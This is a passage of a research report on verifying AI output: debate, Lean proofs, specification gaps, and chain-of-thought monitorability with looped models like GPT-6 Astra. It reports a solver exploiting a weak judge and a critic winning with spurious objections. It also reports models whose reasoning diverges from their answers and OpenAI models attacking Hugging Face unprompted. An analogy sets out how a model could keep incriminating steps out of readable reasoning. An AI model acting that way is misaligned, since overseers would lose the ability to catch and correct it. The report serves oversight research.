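But the model had only 6.3 million parameters and handled numbers up to 10,000, and each new task needs its own verifier and its own model. In theory, interactive proofs, in which the verifier can also ask questions, exist for a huge range of exactly defined problems, but the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) suggests "doubly-efficient" proofs as a remedy, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) and the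 verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no exact definition of a right answer, so nobody can write a sound verifier for them. A language model can act as the verifier instead, though the formal guarantees then no longer hold automatically, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out.

### Debate on harder problems

A second model can also help a weak checker by criticizing the solution. This is a form of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class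 to play both solver and critic, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The solver reasoned privately and then wrote a solution for the judge, an approach broadly in line with Kim and Lee's result.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | 77.3% | – |
| Weak judge after a critique | 74.7% | 2.6 points |
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% | 4.7 points |

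With the judge alone, accuracy soon fell from its peak because the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate kept accuracy near the peak for much longer. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

These losses come from replacing known answers with a weak judge during training, so they aren't a legibility tax in OpenAI's sense. The judge also graded the final answer, not the reasoning, so a model could score well without writing solutions that people can follow.

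Debate slowed training, partly because half of each batch went to the critic. It also needed a word limit, because the judge favoured long arguments and the critic's objections otherwise grew until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words, which stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining more complicated errors. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, also raised the solver's accuracy, but that its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

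A developer can also add a critic without retraining any model, which leaves the solver's accuracy unchanged. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Those judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so soundness improved with little loss of completeness. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument led to no measurable improvement.

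In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and it made the judge less careful. When one judge, gpt-oss-20B, saw only the solver's side, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, it did so in 16–31%, and mostly summarized what the two models had said.

Quotations are easier to check than most arguments because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, though matching the words doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. In several earlier debate experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, and they argued largely from verified quotes. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too, so some of the benefit probably came from finding the evidence.

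People seem to gain more from debate than weak models do, but they still make many mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The starting accuracy was low partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

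Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. A developer who wants to rely on an AI judge would first have to test that judge on questions with known answers, and the results might not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown.

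## What formal proof costs AI in mathematics and software

The judges in the debate experiments had to decide whether an argument was right or merely persuasive. A proof assistant such as Lean avoids that problem because it accepts an argument only if every step follows by a fixed rule. This requires someone to state the claim in exact terms and the producer to write out every step. AI systems can now do this for some of the hardest theorems in mathematics and for a few sizeable programs, but most office work has no exact claim to prove.

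### What Lean checks and what a person reads

Lean's kernel treats a proof as an object built by a small set of rules. Suppose f is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. The kernel accepts "f applied to a" as a proof of B after checking that f takes a proof of A and that a is one. If a proves something else, the kernel rejects the combination, much as a typed assembly language rejects a program that adds 1 to a pointer. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps, and the kernel can check them without trusting the model that wrote the proof.

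A producer could still cheat by adding a convenient axiom, or by using the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so this is easy to catch. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

A person still has to read the statement being proved, which is very short for the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before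 anyone had a proof, so the producer of the proof didn't write its own specification.

Learning to read such statements takes a little training. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of class were enough to check confidently that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly.

But a short statement can rest on long definitions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives two examples in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The company Axiom has used an AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those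 definitions carefully.

The kernel can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. De Moura, who created Lean, still recommends independent checkers, because an attacker then needs two bugs instead of one. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and thinks that storing complete proofs for such checks wastes a lot of memory.

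### The Riemann proof at two lengths

Five days after Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of the original length. Rubinstein checked both versions.

So the length of the first certificate revealed little about how long a certificate had to be. Other AI-written proofs have also been shortened, though by less. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that one about packing spheres in 24 dimensions went from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. If a rule required only a valid certificate, a producer could submit the first one found and shorten it later or not at all.

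Line counts are also a rough measure. Sernau and colleagues published a "readable" edition of their proof with about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition.

The long version was unwieldy but still practical to check. It takes up 61.6 gigabytes when written out as raw steps. Sutherland ran two independent checkers on it. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. Nanoda needed about 37 thread-hours for the same certificate, ten times as much, so a faster checker can matter as much as a shorter proof.

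It is unclear how much checking the shorter version saves. Rubinstein's strictest test of it took five hours, but that test ran six kernels and also compared the statements. The number of lines of source is a poor guide to how much checking a proof needs, because one line can require the kernel to do a long calculation. Five files in the original proof contained calculations so long that one checker stopped at its default limit, and Sutherland had to raise it.

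The Lean and Mathlib communities also guarded against trickery by running the proof checkers on the raw proof steps, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the checkers.

The Lean proof does not explain why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no written proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page account in the style of classical number theory. As of 22 November, the draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and proved none of them outright. Mathematicians could rely on the theorem within a day, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the proof's ideas. That delay doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants a correct answer, but an engineer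 who has to adapt the result to a new case may need the explanation more than the proof.

### Success rates with and without Lean

The Riemann project combined finding a proof with formalizing it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, only the formalization remained, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof in eleven days in 2026. Buzzard, the man in the title, has led a human effort to formalize the same theorem since 2024. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, or about 10.5 million lines excluding generated boilerplate. When Buzzard tried to compile the code, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. By comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on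 packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years of human labour.

Ordinary use of a model is quite different from these showpieces by leading laboratories. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 778 textbook exercises in applied mathematics, both in ordinary language and in Lean.

| Setting | Exercises solved | Tokens per exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, one attempt, range across models | 70.0–83.8% | – |
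| Lean, best model, 32 attempts | 19.7% | 0.26–0.70 million across models |
| Lean, GPT-5.4, 32 attempts | 11.7% | In the same range |
| Lean, GPT-5.4 as an agent with tools | 44.0% | About 1.96 million |
| Lean, the proof system M2F, up to eight hours, 200 exercises | 71.5% | – |

When GPT-5.4 worked as an agent that could see Lean's error messages and repair its proofs, its success rate nearly quadrupled, and it used roughly three to seven times as many tokens (words or parts of words). If its ordinary-language score was within the reported range, it kept between 53% and 63% of that score in Lean, so p in the earlier accounting would be 0.53 to 0.63. M2F, which is built for long proof searches, reached the bottom of the ordinary-language range. The loss therefore depends heavily on tools and computing time, and a single percentage for "formal proof" would be misleading.

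*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in mathematical analysis, the branch that deals with limits and integrals. It used 100 undergraduate problems and 100 from doctoral exams. GPT-5.5 graded the proofs written in ordinary language, and Lean checked the formal ones.

| Model | Undergraduate: ordinary language, one attempt | Undergraduate: Lean, 32 attempts | Doctoral: ordinary language, one attempt | Doctoral: Lean, 32 attempts |
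|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, with 16% and 5% after eight attempts. Part of the gap may come from grading, since a model grading prose can miss errors that Lean would catch, but this is unlikely to explain a fall from 90% to 1%. The models also had to fit each attempt into 32,000 tokens, and they were well behind the best models of late 2026.

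Many failures came from trouble with Lean and its library, Mathlib, and had little to do with mathematical insight. Models cited Mathlib theorems that don't exist, or mixed up two kinds of number that Lean keeps separate. Long and colleagues traced 72.6% of the failed proofs by ordinary models at least partly to library problems, such as a missing lemma or one used wrongly. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports that writing an ordinary proof first and then translating it raised success in Lean from 10 of 63 attempts to 20, but success stayed at zero for integrals and for sequences and series. For one integral, three models found the correct argument, but all three left gaps in the Lean version.

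Work on the library should therefore reduce the loss for every later proof. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors, but it covers some fields poorly, and the first people to formalize proofs in those fields have a lot of extra work to do. Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a library for one specialized field and had its core theory in place within two months.

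Small formal proofs already cost little. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), the two best models cost up to 7.5 cents per attempt on average, and some open models cost up to 96% less. Letting a model revise a failed proof worked better than having it start again.

### Programs that come with a proof

*Vericoding* means giving a model a formal specification and asking for a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program in ordinary language and accepts what the model writes.

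The difficulty depends partly on how much of the proof a tool can find by itself. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that sends most of the work to an automatic solver, so the model mainly adds hints such as loop invariants. Verus does something similar for Rust, but the program also has to satisfy Rust's memory rules. In Lean, the model usually has to write much more of the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models and includes these results:

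| Tool and tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, a set of 157 tasks | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Verus, the same set | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Lean, a different set of 4,006 tasks | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The Dafny and Verus rows are the most informative comparison because they cover the same problems. Changing the language and its verifier more than halved the best model's success rate. A rule that required "verified code" without naming the tool would thus be much easier to satisfy in some languages than in others. The best model's score fell by about eight points in both languages when an ordinary-language description was added to the specification. When given the program and asked only to supply the hints, the best model succeeded on 89.2% of 782 Dafny tasks.

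Those models are now more than a year old, and AI has since verified whole programs. In early 2026 a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The main theorem, as given in the talk *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original.

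A more demanding example is con-leche, the fast checker in the Riemann verification. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote the program and its consistency proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. AI also translated con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool established that the translation follows the same algorithm. CompCert and seL4 took human teams years of work, while for con-leche the scarce resource was an expert who knew what to ask for and could judge the result.

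The proof didn't make con-leche slow. On all of Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Like CompCert's theorem, however, con-leche's specification covers only soundness, and the checker's incompleteness caused trouble in November. The copy that came with Lean couldn't check the original Riemann proof because it didn't support one kind of definition used in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version.

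### Specifications that leave something out

As proofs get cheaper, a wrong specification becomes the most likely way for verified software to fail. Sorting is a simple example. Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes as the specification that each number in the output must be no greater than any number after it. The following Lean program meets that specification:

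```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_is_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

Suppose a customer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output be in order. A program that discards the input and returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so the proof takes one step, and Lean correctly accepts it. The customer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. A partial repair, such as requiring only that the same values appear, would still let a program turn 3, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, dropping the duplicate 1.

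| Requirements on the output | A wrong output they still allow |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | The empty list |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Also no number that isn't in the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Also every number that is in the input | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Also each number as often as in the input | None |

The last row forces the answer 1, 1, 2, 3. Even then, the program might take a year to sort a thousand numbers, because the specification doesn't limit the running time.

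The zlib theorem has a similar gap. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything, or that it can read files that other software has compressed. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. The real program does compress, and the model also had to get it through zlib's test suite.

Attempting a proof exposes some specification errors but not others. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets all the numbers be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and any attempt to prove it will fail. This wastes time but misleads nobody. The sorting specification has the opposite problem. It is too weak, so the proof succeeds more easily than it should. Training that rewards a model for accepted proofs would favour specifications like this one if the model also wrote them. One defence that takes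 little effort is to test a specification on programs known to be wrong. If a program that always returns an empty list passes, the specification needs to be stricter.

Definitions can also cause errors. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* leaves out one extended version of the hypothesis because Mathlib's definition of the function involved gives the value 0 where its infinite sum doesn't converge. A formal statement about where the function is zero would include zeros that the actual function doesn't have.

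A certificate may also be correct but prove something other than the main claim. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 theorems (13%) for which the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. This doesn't undermine the Lean theorem, since a theorem needs only one valid proof, but it means that readers can't treat the Lean code as a check of the written argument.

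Reviewing specifications takes skilled labour. For *MA-ProofBench*, experts drafted each formal statement, then three others translated it back into ordinary mathematics to check whether anything had changed, and at least two of them had to approve it. Long and colleagues relied mainly on language models to review their statements. Even after several rounds of repair, 7.5% of the formal statements that reached the last review were unusable, although all of them compiled.

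### Work without a formal specification

For much valuable work, nobody can write a specification at all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, and its staff graded the results by hand. Its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

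It is hard to imagine a formal specification for "pick out the main findings", so a rule that accepted only formal proofs would exclude that task, even if a program could check some of its calculations.

Results look much stronger where a program can score the answer. The evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the time horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

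Together, the two reports suggest that models improve fastest where checking is automatic. A plausible reason is that a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward each answer that a program accepts, at almost no cost per answer. Hand grading at Epoch's standard is far too slow for that.

But other explanations also fit. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve coding, and their own staff use the results. Models can also learn from vast amounts of code on the internet, whereas an organization's unwritten standards are not in their training data. The tests differ too, since METR's measure requires success only half the time, while Epoch asked whether the work was good enough for a demanding employer. Epoch measured performance at only one point in time, so its results don't show a rate of improvement to compare with METR's. METR does report that models are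 improving at tasks that are hard to score, though its measurements of these are less precise. Progress may take longer to notice where scoring is slow.

On benchmarks in analysis and applied mathematics, ordinary models did far worse in Lean than in prose on the same problems, even though Lean checks every proof automatically. An automatic checker helps only if developers train models with it, using enough examples and good libraries. Pu and colleagues found that a small model trained on many Lean proofs beat several open models of similar or larger size on the undergraduate problems.

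Developers might have models grade work that no program can check. Epoch's results are a reason for caution, because the models ranked their own output above better work by people.

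## Readable reasoning and computation that leaves no record

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought that a person or another model can read, even for work that no program can check, such as picking out the main findings for a report. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain of thought can catch far more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. In the view of the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

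*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. This limits how many steps the model can take in sequence, so for a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models have also been bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

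A model's chain of thought is useful evidence of how it reached its output, but it isn't proof. Given a question x, the model first draws a chain of thought z from a distribution π(z | x), and then an output o from π(o | x, z). An output that contradicts z can still have nonzero probability, so a model can write one thing and answer another. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found models whose reasoning stuck to the stated task while their outputs departed from it.

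In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning visibly affects its answer. They cut chains of thought off at successive points, had the model finish from each point, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, only 41.9% of the chains of thought from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B contained such a passage. For a smaller model making ethical judgements, the figure was 15%. The remaining text may still matter, because small effects can add up and the test counted an effect only when it was at least 95% certain.

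### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Every token of reasoning takes computing time, so developers have a reason to train models to be brief. Anwar and colleagues measured how such training affects a model's written reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-120B answer each training question eight times and rewarded correct answers. When all eight were correct, they also subtracted a penalty that rose from 0 at the median length to 1 for the longest response. After 200 training steps, the median chain of thought on GPQA-Diamond had fallen from 881 tokens to 261.

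They then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two:

score = √(legibility × coverage)

A perfectly clear text that contains little of the reasoning would score 2, with a rating of 4 for clarity and 1 for how much of the reasoning it includes. On GPQA-Diamond, the average score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The average for the worst of four attempts at each question fell further, from 3.639 to 3.141.

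To repair the damage, Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning that carries information about the output. For an output oᵢ and its chain of thought zᵢ, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all sampled chains zₖ)]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.4 on average over all the chains sampled for that question. The reward is then log 2. If the answer is equally likely whichever chain precedes it, the reward is 0. The training concentrated on the least informative chains. It also penalized changes in which outputs follow a given text, so that the model couldn't cheaply invent a private code.

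| Test | Score before and after shortening | Score loss recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original, shortened, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794, 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4%, 44.3%, 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958, 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6%, 75.5%, 76.7% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 3.869, 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9%, 58.8%, 64.2% |

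The repair carried over only weakly to AIME. Both kinds of training used science questions, so AIME's mathematics problems tested transfer. With 60 problems, a gain of 0.057 points could be due to chance.

The shortened model was harder to follow and less accurate than the original. The repair improved both readability and accuracy, although the repaired model still scored almost 14 points below the original on AIME. One AIME problem shows how readability and accuracy can go together. It required counting the values of x strictly between 0 and 2π for which sin 5x = 0. The shortened model counted two solutions for each of five periods, ten in total, and its final answer was off by one. The repaired model listed the solutions, excluded the end points, and found nine.

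The drawback of the repair was a longer chain of thought. On GPQA-Diamond, the repaired model's median was 384 tokens, 47% more than the shortened model's. The original model's median was more than three times the shortened model's.

The score needs some caution because a model assigned it. Scoring by two other models, from Anthropic and Google, showed gains of nearly the same size, but model scores don't show that people could follow the text. The score also favours length. When Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded the shortened model for every token of reasoning, it scored 3.702 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly above the repaired model's 3.657, with chains about 46% longer on average.

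Length is only part of the explanation. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the same training shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 482 to 429 tokens but raised a monitor's accuracy at predicting unsafe responses from 63.8% to 74.6%, with safe and unsafe cases weighted equally. Rewarding length alone lowered accuracy to 58.6%.

It is also unclear how much more misbehaviour a reader would miss when the score falls from 3.794 to 3.480. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a measure closer to an overseer's needs, which multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Scores on one measure cannot be converted into scores on the other.

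### Harder tasks without written steps

When a model solves a problem without writing anything down, it leaves no reasoning to read. Researchers measure this ability by turning off the model's chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute estimated that Astra's time horizon on mathematics without written reasoning was about 30 minutes, apparently about ten times that of earlier OpenAI models. The post gives 5 to 9 minutes as the range expected from Astra's general ability. The institute warned that it had little time for the test and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

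Existing kinds of models can do more reasoning without writing it down. More layers allow more steps before each token, and better training makes better use of them. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the time horizon without written reasoning. If the same ratio held for larger increases, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. The researchers who made the estimate weren't very confident in it because the models they compared also differed in other ways.

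OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that conclusion with an analogy. A revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it for train times and food prices, as long as the plot stays out of it. Similarly, a model could write down the harmless parts of a long task and do only the incriminating part without writing. The argument is sound, but it applies only if the incriminating part is short enough for the model to do that, so the measured time horizon matters a great deal.

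### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, which every layer changes. When the model writes a word, it reduces those numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes *latent reasoning* as moving intermediate steps into the hidden states, so the model doesn't have to put every step into words. This saves the work of writing those steps out, but a person can't read them.

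The *looped transformer*, the version that has attracted most attention, runs some or all of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. With three layers and two loops, the order can be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, or 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The model performs six layers of computation but stores the weights of only three.

Looping a model N times multiplies its training computation by about N. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.

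| Looped model | Parameters | Loops | Fair ordinary rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 | About 112 billion parameters |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 4 | About 10.4 billion |
| Loopie | 20 billion, 2 billion active per token | 2 | 30 billion, 3 billion active |

Loopie, which Gao and colleagues built, is the largest looped model with published tests. They report that it substantially outperformed ordinary models that cost the same to train. The ordinary rival runs 48 layers once, with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Loopie runs 27 layers twice, with 2,304 numbers. Computation grows roughly with the number of layer runs and the square of the width, so Loopie does

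(54 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

times as much per token. A training step still took about as long, because storing fewer layers freed enough memory to process twice as many examples at once on each device. Most of the advantage thus comes from better use of the hardware during training. A finished Loopie still does more computation per token than its rival.

Kahn gives a much larger figure, citing studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones while using 50–90% less computing power. This is hard to reconcile with earlier work described by Gao and colleagues, in which looping mainly saved parameters and spending the same computation on a larger model usually gave better results. Developers would probably save less than 90%.

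GPT-6 Astra is the only frontier model known to use looping, and it loops only part of its network. The news site The Information first reported this in September 2026. OpenAI researchers objected to the alarm that followed, saying they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops, but OpenAI hasn't published the number. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the comparison also doesn't show how much deeper Astra's computation is than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

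The same post describes a disagreement about how much depth to allow. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, had proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through readable words. Roger estimated that GPT-3 performed about 400 per token, so it could have looped 250 times and stayed within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, replied that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low. Irving had asked specialists in the theory of computation, and their answer suggests that a reader can't rely on a model just because it occasionally writes a word.

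So far, the largest looped models have used the fewest loops. That is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that using many loops isn't worthwhile at scale, but nobody has published a test of this on a frontier-sized model. Looped models also have a setting that ordinary transformers lack, the number of loops, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worries that OpenAI could raise it in a finished model with little or no further training. Huginn, for example, ran with 64 loops after training mostly with about 32 or fewer.

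### The 2025 position paper and its replies

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned about this more than a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper's 41 authors, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and urged developers to work together to preserve it. In his 2025 talk, Korbak listed four threats: text drifting away from legible English, direct pressure on the text during training, indirect effects of training, and a move to latent reasoning. He recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

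In September 2026, Pachocki, one of the 41, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, none of which is a change of design. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. And they have become much more capable without written reasoning.

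Some replies to the alarm over Astra treat the design as a side issue. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, as a larger ordinary model also does. This is right for two models of equal depth, but looping makes great depth easier to reach. Training a very deep ordinary model is slow and expensive, while a looped model can train with a few loops and may then run with more.

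Other researchers question how fragile the opportunity is. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability even when that isn't the aim. Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability deliberately, as they already do for good behaviour. Their results support this for the open models they tested, but they don't know how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade a monitor. Astra's decline came after extensive training, much of it presumably on tasks with checkable answers, so training on such tasks can't be relied on to improve monitorability.

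### Efficiency or evasion

There is little sign here that capability moves into unverified channels because checking is a burden, as the leakage view holds. Developers shorten reasoning to save tokens, and Gao and colleagues looped layers to get more out of their hardware. Kahn adds that businesses had been complaining about the cost of frontier models, and that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. Developers would have these motives even if nobody read a chain of thought. OpenAI even gave the wish to keep checking as its reason for limiting the loops in Astra.

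Training a model on the results of checking its reasoning text can make that text less informative. Developers can avoid this by leaving the text out of the reward, but that wouldn't bring back reasoning that a model no longer writes because it takes too many tokens or is unnecessary. Recovering that reasoning would mean accepting longer outputs, for example 47% more tokens.

A rule that only required a chain of thought wouldn't achieve this, because a developer could comply with a few lines of text while the model did most of its reasoning in its hidden states. The rule would also have to limit how much the model can do without the text. The AI Security Institute's test measures roughly that, but outsiders can't repeat it on Astra because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version with reasoning switched off.

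A cap on loops would be easier to write. At Loopie's scale, developers would lose a real but modest training advantage. The cap would not affect ordinary models that need less written reasoning as they improve. OpenAI attributes Astra's decline mainly to that kind of improvement. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests there may be another cause as well, because the fall was larger than the trend would predict, and expresses hope that OpenAI is wrong. Developers could reverse a mistake in training or design, but if models become less readable simply by becoming more capable, keeping them readable may mean giving up some of that capability.

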